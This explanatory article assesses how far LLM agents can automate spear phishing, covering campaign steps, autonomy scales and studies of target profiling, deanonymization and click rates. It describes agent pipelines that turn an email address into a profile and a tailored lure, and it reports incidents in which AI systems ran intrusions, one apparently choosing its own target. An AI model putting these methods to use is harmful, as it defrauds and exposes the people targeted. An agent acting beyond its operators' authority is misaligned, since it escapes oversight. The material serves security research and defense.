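# Automated spear phishing with LLM agents: which steps run without people and which still need them

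## What a spear-phishing campaign involves and what an LLM agent adds

Phishing is fraud by message, in which the sender poses as a bank, an employer or an acquaintance to get the recipient to give up a password, open a harmful file or send money. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists half a dozen definitions, all of which are based on deception by electronic means.

Generic phishing sends everyone the same text, while spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. *Phishing attacks*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts mass campaigns sent indiscriminately to millions of inboxes with targeted ones, in which the attacker uses information about a company or its employees to make a message more persuasive. MITRE's *Phishing*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, defines spear phishing as an attack on a specific individual, company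 or industry. That definition is broad enough to include one email written for all the students of a university. The narrower sense, a message tailored to one person, matters more for automation because people used to do that tailoring by hand.

Business email compromise overlaps with spear phishing. *Business Email Compromise*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), defines it as a scam on businesses and individuals who handle legitimate requests to transfer funds. According to the notice, the criminal frequently takes over a real email account to carry out the scam. The criminal may get into that account through spear phishing or ordinary computer intrusion, and plenty of spear phishing aims to steal secrets and involves no payment. IC3 put losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud at $8.6 billion. The total does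 not show how much of the loss came from tailored messages, or how much came from those written by AI.

### The six steps of a campaign

A campaign has six steps, though attackers skip some and repeat others. As a fictional example, suppose the target is Ruth Calder, a finance manager at a regional orchestra.

The attacker first finds and profiles Calder. The starting point is an aim, such as reaching somebody who can approve payments, and whatever is on the public web. The attacker reads the orchestra's staff page, its annual accounts, Calder's entry on a professional network and a local news story about repairs to the concert hall. Collecting public information before contact is called reconnaissance. It produces a target profile, a short summary of who she is, whom she works with, what she is busy with this month and how to reach her.

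The writing step turns the profile into a lure, the message that asks the target to click, reply, pay or hand over information. The attacker needs a sender she would expect to hear from and a reason for writing that fits what she is doing that week. Both come from the profile, so a fluent email about the wrong building project will probably work less well than a clumsy one about the right project.

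Sending the lure requires the target's address, an account to send from and, if the lure contains a link, a web page for it to open. Somebody must have the account and page ready beforehand. This set-up work, which also includes choosing targets and writing instructions, is easy to overlook in a description of an automated campaign. Once sent, the message may reach Calder's inbox, go to her spam folder or never arrive, and the attacker often cannot tell which.

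Many campaigns then need a conversation. According to the NCSC, the Russian hacking group Star Blizzard researches its targets' interests and contacts, opens with harmless correspondence on a topic likely to engage them, and builds rapport, sometimes over an extended period, before it sends a malicious link. With Calder, the input at each turn would be the whole correspondence so far, including her latest reply. The output would be another reply and, if the attack goes well, enough trust to make the request.

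Adjustment runs alongside the other steps and means changing the plan based on the record of what has happened. For example, Calder may have opened the message but not answered, or a colleague may have reported it. The new plan might involve new wording, a different colleague or giving up on the orchestra.

The campaign pays only when a response leads to a loss for the victim. Calder may click the link and then close the page, or approve a transfer that her bank stops. Researchers mostly report the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link, because they can measure it without stealing from anyone. An attacker's income also depends on the conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in a gain for the attacker.

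### Why personal attention limited scale

An attacker working by hand has to repeat most of this work for every target. The security researcher John Seymour told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that spear phishing "takes tens of minutes per target". *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains the economic consequences. The costs of a scalable attack hardly depend on the number of users attacked, whereas each additional user in a targeted attack requires effort. Scalable attacks therefore reach orders of magnitude more people, and the targeted attacker has to compensate by choosing victims of above-average value. This works only if the attacker can identify those victims and if value is concentrated in a few people.

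To profit, an attacker needs *p* × *g* > *c*, where *c* is the cost of working on one target, *p* is the chance that the attempt ends in a gain, and *g* is the size of the gain. At half an hour per target and $100 an hour, *c* is $50. If one attempt in fifty succeeds, each success has to bring in more than $2,500. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing it may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

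Language models lower the cost *c*. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) estimated that preparing emails for 112 people took 590 minutes manually and five minutes with GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) inferred from Herley's argument that once a tailored message costs almost nothing, attackers can profitably target ordinary people as well as the rich and powerful. How far this holds depends on how much of *c* is saved, because *c* includes labour in all six steps. Saving time on the email is not much help to an attacker who must still spend an hour answering Calder's replies.

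### From a chatbot to an agent

A large language model (LLM) produces text in response to text. When a chatbot drafts an email, a person supplies the facts about Calder, then reads, corrects and sends the result. An LLM agent is the same kind of model run in a loop with tools such as web search, a browser or an email account. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model's output names an action, such as a search for the orchestra's staff page. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a set limit. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM agents security duality*, trace the shift to the years from 2020, when retrieval of outside documents and tool use turned static models into systems that act over many steps.

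In a pipeline, the output of each stage becomes the input of the next. Some stages can be agents and others ordinary code. The tool in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) follows a fixed five-stage workflow in which an agent does the reconnaissance. The division of work between people and models ranges from a model drafting while a person acts to a model also doing the set-up and repairing its own failures.

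Chaining the stages removes the person who might have noticed a mistake between them. Suppose the reconnaissance stage finds two Ruth Calders online and merges them, so that the finance manager's profile includes another woman's marathon running. If the writing stage doesn't check the profile, the lure will refer to a race she never ran. She ignores it, and the adjustment stage, which has no other feedback, changes the wording or the sender but keeps the marathon. Xu and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which defects that an agent inherits from its model, such as fabricated content, can do more harm once the system acts on them, and small compromises can grow into failures of the whole run.

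If each of six steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six succeed in only 53% of runs, so a high score on one step is weak evidence that a whole campaign will work. An attacker who can easily make thousands of attempts can tolerate half of them failing, but one who wants Calder in particular may get only one try before she grows suspicious. An agent can also catch some of its own errors, for instance by rechecking a doubtful fact, which a fixed script cannot do unless its programmer foresaw the problem.

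### Automation from 2016 to 2023

Automated campaigns are older than LLM agents. In 2016 Seymour and Tully, in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, presented SNAP_R, a tool that took a list of Twitter usernames, selected the users who looked valuable or likely to respond, picked a topic from each one's posts, generated a tweet with a small neural network and posted it with a link. Language models of the time wrote poor English, which mattered less on Twitter, where posts were limited to 140 characters and readers tolerated broken English. An earlier project that sent machine-written emails had drawn 2 responses from 41. In a test on 90 users, Seymour and Tully reported a click rate between 30% and 66% of posts sent. Seymour and Tully (2018), in *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, explained the range. Every link was visited, but some of the visitors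 were web crawlers. They counted as human the 30% that came through Twitter's own link service, and as possibly human another 36% from countries where crawlers seemed unlikely. They also compared the tool with one person doing the same task for two hours. The tool reached 819 users and drew at most 275 clicks (34% of posts sent), while the person reached 129 and drew 49 (38%). The tool got more clicks only because it sent more posts, and the person used ready-made messages without tailoring each one. Seymour and Tully called SNAP_R "end-to-end", but it covered only profiling, writing and sending. Its links led to Google's home page, and when some recipients replied that the link was broken and asked for another, the tool had no component for answering them.

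With LLMs, automated phishing no longer depended on a medium where readers overlook clumsy writing. Hazell had GPT-4 write a script that collected the Wikipedia page of every British member of parliament elected in 2019, used GPT-3.5 to condense each page into a biography, and generated individual emails for more than 600 members. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. The main steps took as little as a few hours, and Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity. GPT-4's emails used far more personal detail than those of the older GPT-3, though Hazell conceded that parts of them read as exaggerated or contrived. Hazell never sent the emails, so the study is good evidence about cost and fluency but provides no evidence about whether a politician would have clicked. Members of parliament are also unusually easy to profile, since each has an encyclopedia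 page in a similar format and is unlikely to be confused with a namesake. Apart from producing a rudimentary piece of malicious code, the demonstration went no further than writing the emails. Hazell expected agents to go further by holding conversations to win a target's trust, and pointed to Auto-GPT, an experimental agent of that year, as an early sign.

In 2023, Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 112 students, whom they assigned at random to four groups. An ordinary phishing email taken from the web drew clicks from 19–28% of its group, and GPT-4's email from 30–44%. An email that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for writing deceptive messages by hand, drew 69–79%, and one that combined GPT-4 with those rules drew 43–81%. The lower figures are shares of all messages sent. The higher ones leave out students who neither clicked nor answered a later survey, because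 they may never have looked at their inbox. Such students seem to have made up nearly half of the combined group, which accounts for its wide range. On either count, GPT-4 alone did clearly worse than the human method. But each group had only about 28 people, so a single click moved the rate by more than three points, and the students had signed up expecting targeted marketing. Every email offered a gift card from the same coffee chain, with little beyond a name or a university to make it personal, so the experiment tested spear phishing in MITRE's loose sense but hardly in the narrow one. People also chose the theme, tried out several prompts and sent the batches. Heiding and colleagues found no gap between model and human method in their 2026 experiment, in which fully automated emails and emails by human experts each drew clicks from 54% of recipients.

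## How to judge whether a step has been automated

In their 2024 experiment, published in 2026, Heiding and colleagues called one group of emails "fully automated". The phrase could mean that software ran a whole campaign from a one-line goal, or only that nobody edited the emails before they went out. To tell which, a reader has to find out what people did and when.

### Four degrees of automation

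The four degrees in the table are a yardstick drawn up for this reference, not a published standard.

| Degree | Who does what | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | AI drafts and a person acts | If the person stops working, does anything still happen? In an assisted step, nothing does. |
| Supervised | AI acts and a person checks | Did somebody have the job of looking, and the power to stop an action before it took effect? |
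| Unattended | AI acts alone after human set-up | Could everyone have gone home between the start of the run and its end? |
| Self-directed | AI also does the set-up and repairs its own failures | Given only an aim, did the system get what it needed and recover when something broke? |

Suppose a fraudster wants to email an orchestra's finance manager. If a chatbot drafts the email and the fraudster pastes it into a mail program, the sending is assisted. If an agent prepares the email and waits for approval, the sending is supervised. If the agent sends the email without approval from an account the fraudster opened, the sending is unattended. If the agent also obtains the account and finds another when the provider closes it, the sending is self-directed.

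Each degree of automation describes a single step. An agent may profile a target unattended but leave the fraudster to answer her replies, in which case the fraudster's typing speed limits how fast the campaign can grow. A claim about a whole campaign should therefore give the degree of its least automated essential step. The timing of a check also matters. Someone who reads the emails a day after they were sent can improve the next batch but has not supervised the one already sent.

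The degrees of automation don't measure how well a step is done. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, separates an agent's autonomy (how far it acts without its user) from its capability (how well it does on tests). It notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which makes the two easy to confuse. If an agent working unattended congratulates Calder on a marathon she never ran, it has done the step badly, but the step is still automated. Unattended work also doesn't require an advanced model. SNAP_R, the 2016 Twitter tool, profiled targets, wrote messages and posted them by itself once people had given it a list of usernames.

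### How published scales draw the lines

*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) traces ten-level autonomy scales back to a 1978 taxonomy. Coarser scales followed, including the engineering society SAE's scale for self-driving cars, and several researchers have adapted these older schemes to cybersecurity.

The scale closest to the four degrees comes from Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, which covers 274 papers. Level 0 systems only make recommendations and level 1 systems are copilots for a human operator, so both count as assisted. Level 2 systems carry out parts of a workflow but need approval at critical points, so they count as supervised. Level 3 systems plan and execute the whole workflow with "minimal or no human intervention", which covers both unattended and self-directed systems. Shahriar and colleagues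 stress that a level describes the authority a system is designed to hold. The same model can therefore be used in a level 1 copilot and a level 3 agent. They found attacking agents to be more autonomous than defending ones, which often have to wait for human approval, so a low level may reflect an organisation's rules more than a technical limit.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for security work on software, distinguishes between level L2, where a person approves each action, and L3, where a person sets limits in advance and watches. Heiding and colleagues needed about a minute to check an AI-written email even when they changed nothing, so approving a thousand emails one by one, as L2 requires, would take nearly 17 hours. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses "in the loop" for a person who approves every action, but *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security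 Operations Centers* (2025), which grades tools for defenders, uses "human-in-the-loop" for a level at which analysts step in only in exceptional cases. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a system had a human in the loop unless they also know what the human did.

The strictest scale, from Mayoral-Vilches's *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), runs from 0 to 5 and reserves level 5 for systems that need no human intervention under any conditions. A system falls short of level 5 if a person can veto it at any point, even in a later review. His main example is XBOW, a tool that topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws. Its makers advertised it as needing "no human input", but their security team reviewed its reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that people and AI achieved the result together. He has a stake in the argument because he develops a rival tool, and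 XBOW's team said it reviewed the reports to comply with the leaderboard's policy on automated tools. By the four degrees, the search for flaws may have been unattended while the reporting was supervised. A criminal has no such policy to comply with and could skip the review, though more errors would get through.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) defines an autonomous cyber weapon as one that selects targets from a set and chooses its actions without a person approving each engagement. The paper excludes three incidents because people had authorised the actions. A state still authorises the deployment, so the term covers systems that run unattended as well as those that direct themselves. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* also offers five levels, but they grade how sophisticated the malware is, not how work is divided between people and software.

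*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* criticizes these scales for rating a system at design time. A system built to run alone may still have had an engineer restarting it every hour. The paper also mentions critics who consider discrete levels meaningless or even dangerous. Their criticism is fair when a single number describes a system with both automated and manual steps, which is a good reason to grade each step separately and by what people did during the run.

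### Why set-up needs a degree of its own

In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI ran the whole intrusion without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' system exploited flaws in widely used software. One of the system's configuration files included instructions for the user on where to enter API keys, the credentials that give a program access to an outside service such as a language model. The attack was therefore unattended, but it was not self-directed, because the design still relied on a person to supply the keys.

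In the summer of 2026, a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, came closer to the fourth degree. OpenAI attributed it to a combination of its own models. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the security researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer described it as "almost entirely self-directed", partly because the agent had apparently chosen Hugging Face as its target by itself, a decision normally made during set-up. Neither case was phishing, which also requires the system to persuade somebody.

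Other claims give a percentage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an AI developer that caught an attacker automating 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people involved only at critical decision points. People were still supervising the work, which limits how many attacks a team can run. If people still do a share *s* of the work on each attack, the same team can run at most 1/*s* times as many attacks as before, or five times as many when *s* is 20% and ten times when it is 10%. Removing the last human decision removes this limit, so going from 90% to 100% matters more to an attacker than going from 80% to 90%.

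### Questions to put to a claim of full automation

1. Who chose the targets? If researchers picked them, the result does not show that the system can find suitable victims. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested phishing emails on about 7,700 people at a university and assumed that the attacker already had their addresses.
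2. Who wrote the instructions? Detailed instructions from an expert put that expert's knowledge into every email.
3. Who supplied the accounts and servers? These cost money and time, and providers can shut them down. A system that received them ready-made has not shown that it can replace them.
4. Who reviewed the output, and did they do so before it reached anyone? It also helps to know why. An ethics board may demand a check that an attacker would skip.
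5. Did anyone exempt the mail from filtering? Organisations that test their own staff often tell their filters to let the test emails through. The click rate then measures persuasion, and overstates what the same emails would achieve from outside.
6. What outcome did the study count? A click is worth less to an attacker than a password, and a password less than a completed payment. A rate among delivered messages is also higher than a rate among all those sent, unless every message arrives.
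7. How strong was the human baseline? In the study by Czybik and colleagues, AI-written spear phishing drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients. That looks impressive beside the 3.9% for generic phishing and poor beside the 24.2% for spear phishing that people wrote by hand for each recipient.
8. Did the participants know that something was coming? A warning about phishing probably lowers click rates. A notice to expect interesting offers may raise them.
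9. How old were the models? Czybik and colleagues restricted themselves to models that an attacker could run privately, and call their result a conservative lower bound.

Statements that AI cannot yet do something go out of date quickly too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said that nobody had reported an end-to-end AI cyberattack in the real world. It attributed this to agents being unreliable over long sequences of steps, where they lost track of their progress or failed to recover from simple errors. In September, SiliconANGLE reported that Google's analysts had still seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets, but two months later the same analysts announced one.

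### The human work behind the "fully automated" emails

Heiding and colleagues use "fully automated" to mean that AI models generate, carry out and adapt the whole campaign without human intervention, from collecting information to fine-tuning delivery. They do not mention set-up in this definition, although people did much of it.

The team recruited volunteers as targets through flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, and the team gave both to the reconnaissance agent. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this made it easy to identify the right person even when the name was common. An agent given only the name Ruth Calder would be more likely to confuse her with the marathon runner. The help was partly realistic, since an attacker who starts from the orchestra's staff page also knows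 where she works and what she does. But the tool's accuracy in the experiment applies to targets whose affiliation and field somebody has already supplied.

Human experts wrote the instruction templates. After extensive testing, the final template was more than 2,000 characters long. The templates drew on two published guides to persuasion, which the team also used for the human expert email. The experiment therefore compared a model that adapted this expertise to each person with an email that people wrote using much the same expertise. People also selected the model after comparing several, and they bought and configured the domains that sent the emails. The sending schedule followed a published manual, so the model did not work out the best delivery.

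Building the tool took about 260 hours. That is about five hours for each of the 51 people who received its emails, with or without human corrections, and far longer than writing to them by hand would take. With 10,000 recipients, it would be about a minute and a half each. An attacker builds the tool only once, so these hours hardly count against the claim that automation reduces the labor of large campaigns. But someone with no knowledge of phishing or programming would not have had the template or the tool, which weakens any claim that AI replaced the experts.

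The claim of automation is better supported for the run itself. In the fully automated group, the tool researched the participants, wrote the emails and sent them without human input. The researchers graded the emails only afterwards. No IT department exempted the messages from filtering, and filters blocked none of the AI-written ones. In pilot tests, filters did block some of the generic emails meant for the control group, and the team reworded or dropped these to measure people's reactions rather than the filters. This probably raised the control group's click rate, so it did not exaggerate the AI's advantage.

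Adaptation, the third part of the definition, has much weaker support. The tool recorded clicks, and its design included a loop for revising the templates based on them. However, experts were still writing the templates, and the study does not compare emails from before and after a revision. It also did not test conversation. Clicking led to a survey, so the only outcome was a click.

The participants were told to expect targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the team would track their clicks. The briefing may have made them more willing to open a link, and the absolute click rates might be lower among people who had not signed up for anything. But it cannot explain the whole effect, because the control group got the same briefing and only 12% clicked.

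The study relied mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were two years old by late 2026. Newer models may be able to complete steps that these two failed at. The steps they completed are better evidence than the ones they failed, since newer models can presumably do at least as well.

The human baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. The researchers wrote one email about a cross-disciplinary research project, broad enough to suit everyone in the group, and sent it to all of them with little more than the name changed, although the label "human expert emails" suggests that a specialist studied each target. A formatting error affected the link in 11 of the 24 copies. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The gap may be chance, as Heiding and colleagues say, but the expert group's result still mixes two versions of the email.

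### What equal click rates can show

The expert email's click rate of 54.2% represents 13 clicks among 24 people, and the automated emails' rate of 53.8% implies 14 clicks among 26. (Heiding and colleagues elsewhere count 25 automated emails, but no whole number of clicks out of 25 gives 53.8%.) These nearly identical rates don't establish that the AI was as good as the experts.

Small groups do not support that conclusion. The reader wants to know what share would click if thousands of similar people received the same kind of email. A group of 26 gives only a rough estimate of that share, because a few people who are unusually likely or unlikely to click may be in it by chance. A 95% confidence interval shows how rough the estimate is. It is a range around the measured rate, calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of every 100 studies.

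Heiding and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which suits small groups. For a measured rate *p* among *n* people, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), can produce impossible values. For the three clicks among 26 people in the control group, it gives a lower end below zero.

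The 95% Wilson interval is 35.5% to 71.2% for 14 clicks among 26 people, and 35.1% to 72.1% for 13 among 24. These results are therefore consistent with true click rates of 40% for the automated emails and 65% for the expert email, or the reverse. A 95% interval for the difference between the two rates, calculated by a related method, runs from about -26 to +26 percentage points.

The same data do support the conclusion that the automated emails outperformed the control emails. The control group's interval runs from 4% to 29%, entirely below that of the automated emails, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The team planned for this kind of comparison, choosing enough participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, which with 25 people in each group means a difference of roughly 35 to 40 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference between AI and experts with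 the same reliability would take nearly 400 people in each group.

Even that would not settle whether the model or the experts write better phishing emails. The intervals account for chance in who took part, but not in which email the experts wrote. Sending that one email to 400 people would measure its click rate precisely but would not show much about experts in general. A fair test would need many emails from several experts, all given the same information about the target as the model.

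## Finding and profiling targets

An attacker often starts with only a target's name or email address. To build a profile, an agent has to collect text from the web, decide whom it is about, and find facts that matter to the target, such as a current project or a new job. A program can search and open pages for as long as somebody pays for it. Deciding whom the text is about is harder, because people share names, use nicknames and leave different traces on different sites. Mistakes are also difficult to notice, because the profile may be a detailed and accurate description of somebody else.

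### Collecting personal data

In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents collect contact details for computer science professors at ten leading universities. Each agent was given a university's name and had to list the professors there, then look up each one's details. An agent based on GPT-4o that could search, open pages and follow links found 570 professors. It found the correct email address for 95.9% of them, the office address for 91.2%, the personal web page for 77.7% and the phone number for 71.4%. A simpler agent that could only search took about nine seconds and cost about two cents per person. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused the task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as GPT-4o. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the models never refused to do reconnaissance.

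The reported figures somewhat overstate the agents' accuracy, because Kim and colleagues asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any of the five answers was right. An attacker who gets three different phone numbers still has to find out which one works. Professors are also easy targets, because university pages usually list the name right beside the address. The search-only agent did worse on phone numbers and offices because it received only short excerpts from pages, which often mixed the details of several professors.

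Agents find much less about people who work outside universities. In another part of the study, agents received only a volunteer's email address and wrote messages to that person. The 60 volunteers then checked the messages written for them. For each type of message, at most 12.1% of the 33 academics said that nothing in it matched them. Among the 27 people who worked elsewhere, the figure reached 40.7%, even when the agent could search the web. Much of the research on automated phishing uses students and researchers, so its profiling results are probably better than they would be for the general public.

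The evidence is also limited in language and setting. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for gathering public information, discusses a group of studies on automated collection. All of them used English-language pages on the ordinary web, and none tested the effect of planted false information.

### From an email address to a person

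*Artificial Scams*, Maroni's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, gives the most detailed test of the whole step. Maroni built a chain of agents that starts with only an email address and runs entirely on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

Suppose the target's email address begins with "rcalder". One agent reads the part before the @ sign and lists possible owners, such as Rachel, Robert and Ruth Calder, with a probability for each. Another agent searches LinkedIn, Instagram, Facebook and X for profiles matching each sufficiently probable name. Other components copy the public content of those profiles. If several names are still possible, a validating agent compares them with the copied text and picks the most plausible one. Two more agents then choose a topic and write the email. If the search finds no profiles, the system uses a generic message.

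Before sending anything, Maroni tested most of the components on people whose identities were known. The name-guessing agent did best on 2,000 internal addresses from Enron, a former energy company whose emails are a standard research dataset. Its list of guesses included the right name for 90.7% of them and ranked it first for 79.6%. For 1,821 addresses from outside Enron, the figures were 46.7% and 35.3%. For 152 addresses from personal websites and blogs, the list included the right name for 55.9%. The agent's guesses about the website owners' employers were all wrong, often because it mistook a personal web domain for a company. Maroni then restricted it to naming employers it was certain of.

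The gap between 90.7% and 55.9% comes mostly from the addresses. When a company builds every address from first and last names, the address contains its owner's name, whereas a nickname may contain no name for any model to find. Maroni's agent was also limited by its design, because it worked only from the characters in the address. The agents that Kim and colleagues tested searched the web for the address, which can lead to a page that names the owner, so a newer system might do better than 55.9% on personal addresses.

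Maroni tested the profile search on 200 people whose own websites linked to their social media accounts. The left-hand column below gives the thesis's main figures, which are shares of all cases, including those where the person had no account on that platform. The other two columns are derived from the thesis's breakdown of the errors.

| Platform | Right profile found, of all cases | Right profile found, where the person had one | Right person, where the system returned a profile |
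|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 56.7% | 64% | 79% |
| X | 33.6% | 50% | 61% |
| Instagram | 35.4% | 47% | 48% |
| Facebook | 11.6% | 34% | 20% |

The 11.6% for Facebook is low partly because only about a third of the people had linked an account there. The right-hand column matters more to an attacker, who sees only what the system returns. Four out of five Facebook profiles it returned were wrong, as were about half of the Instagram profiles. A few of these may have been real accounts that their owners had not linked. LinkedIn did best, probably because its profiles show an employer and job title, which help separate people with the same name. Maroni acknowledges that the agent does not explicitly solve the problem of namesakes.

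The percentages fit a total of 277 cases, more than the 200 people in the dataset, so the agent probably ran once for each candidate name. If so, some searches started with the wrong name, and the search itself works better than it appears to in the table.

Copying the text was much easier. The component that reads Instagram profiles succeeded in 96.3% of its attempts, where a success could include reading the wrong person's profile.

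### How an early mistake reaches the email

The validating agent ended up with the right name for 77 of 152 addresses (50.7%). The name-guessing agent, which read the addresses first, had put the right name on its list for only 85. If both figures come from the same run, the validating agent chose correctly in 77 of the 85 cases in which it could, or about 91%, and most of the failures happened at the name-guessing step.

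When the system profiles the wrong person, the email's topic is less likely to suit the target. Maroni found that 85.5% of topics were relevant to the profile the system had found, but only 50.5% were relevant to the target's real profiles. The 35-point gap reflects cases where the topic-choosing agent picked a topic that suited the profile it was given, but the profile belonged to someone else. The last agent then turned the topic into a fluent email, and Maroni judged 93.5% of the emails well written.

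The system would not have caught this error, because it checks only whether each agent's output has the required format and restarts the run if it does not. A correctly formatted profile of the wrong person passes. An evaluator who reads only the finished emails would miss the error too. Evaluators have to compare a tool's profiles with the real people to know how accurate it is.

One person judged all the topics, and relevance is partly subjective. The two topic figures also appear to be percentages of all 200 people, although the dataset had no email address for 48 of them. The system would have needed something else to start from for those 48, presumably a name. The 50.5% may therefore be too high for a system that has only an address. But Maroni added the component that reads LinkedIn profiles only after these tests, so the finished system had more information to use.

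### The trial with students

Maroni then sent personalised emails from the system to 28 students and a generic phishing email to 28 others. Eight people in the personalised group clicked (28.6% of messages sent), compared with one in the generic group (3.6%). One of the generic emails bounced. If the two kinds of email were equally effective, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time.

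The groups also differed in ways other than personalisation. The first group consisted of volunteers from courses related to cybersecurity and machine learning, who had agreed to let the researchers process their public data and knew they might receive a message. The university's IT department supplied the second group from the engineering students in its regular anti-phishing programme, and their email went out about three weeks later. Maroni thinks the volunteers may have been unusually cautious, but they may also have been curious about a message they were half expecting. The trial shows that the system can produce emails that some people click, but it is weaker evidence of how many clicks were due to personalisation.

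The volunteers had given their real names and, if they wished, links to their profiles. The system received only their email addresses, and Maroni used the names and links to check its results. The system got the name right for 23 of the 28, a much better rate than for the personal websites, probably because university addresses tend to contain the owner's name.

None of the five people whom the system misnamed clicked, compared with eight of the 23 whom it named correctly. Maroni concludes that the right name seems to be a necessary condition for success. That is plausible, since a wrong name at the top of an email is hard to miss, but five people are too few to establish it. If names made no difference and eight of the 28 people were going to click anyway, the chance that all eight would be among the 23 is

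C(23, 8) / C(28, 8) = 490,314 / 3,108,105 ≈ 16%,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*.

The evidence on topics is stronger. Seven of the 14 people who received an email on a relevant topic clicked, compared with one of the 14 who received an irrelevant or generic topic. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. But Maroni did not assign the topics at random. The system can find a relevant topic only for people who reveal something about themselves online, and such people may click more readily whatever the topic. Emails with the wrong name probably also tended to have the wrong topic, so the name and topic comparisons may partly measure the same failure.

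If relevance does cause the difference, finding the right person and interests every time could have raised the click rate from 29% to around 50%. Misidentifying people would then have lowered the click rate more than any weakness in the system's writing.

Mistakes can also expose an attack. Three people in the personalised group replied to the email. One said the name was wrong, another said the supposed interest was wrong, and the third recognised the message as phishing. In a company, any of them might have told the security team, which could then have warned everyone else.

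### What a head start is worth

Heiding and colleagues report much better profiles. They judged 88% accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described the wrong person. Their agent typically stopped after reading two to five sources.

This does not show that their agent was better at identifying people, because it already had each participant's affiliation and field and so had far less to work out than a system that starts with "rcalder". The participants also came from universities, where a lot of information about people is public. The study produced only 51 AI-written emails, so the 4% is one or two people, and the true error rate could well be above 10%.

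The attacker's starting information determines which study is the better guide. An attacker working from a company's staff page has much the same head start as in the other study, while one with a leaked list of private email addresses is in the same position as Maroni's system.

In one group of the experiment, the researchers could correct the profiles before the tool wrote the emails, and they corrected 8% of them. Whenever the agent had found the right person, they saw no need to add anything. The corrections took about a minute on average, whereas compiling four profiles by hand took the researchers more than 23 minutes per person. An attacker can therefore save most of the labour and still have a person resolve the doubtful cases.

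### Agents that work out who somebody is

Several studies from 2026 test identification by itself. Most of them reverse the task, giving an agent text with the names removed and asking who wrote it. As in profiling, the central problem is deciding whether two sets of traces belong to the same person.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an agent with web search could identify 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had openly linked their LinkedIn profiles. They gave the agent a summary of each member's posts, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent identified 226 people correctly (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer in 86. About 90% of the names it gave were right, and the cost was $1 to $4 per person. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link their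 accounts in public are easier to identify than most. Of 36 people who had discussed software careers on Reddit, the agent identified only nine, named the wrong person once and gave no answer for 26.

The validating agent in Maroni's system always picks somebody, and the email is then based on that person, whether or not the choice is correct. A system that drops doubtful cases reaches fewer people but sends fewer emails based on the wrong person's details. This suits a mass campaign with plenty of other targets, but it does not help an attacker who wants to reach a particular person, such as Ruth Calder.

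Identification also gets harder as the number of possible matches grows. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues started from a LinkedIn profile and had models look for the same person's Hacker News account. They set the system to be cautious enough that 90% of its matches were right, and measured recall, the share of people whose account it found. Recall was 90% with ten candidate accounts and 55% with 89,000. A straight-line fit gives

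recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ *N*,

where *N* is the number of candidates, so each tenfold increase costs about nine percentage points. With 100 million candidates, the formula predicts a recall of 27%, but the researchers did not test anything near that size. Everybody they searched for did have an account among the candidates, which an attacker could not take for granted.

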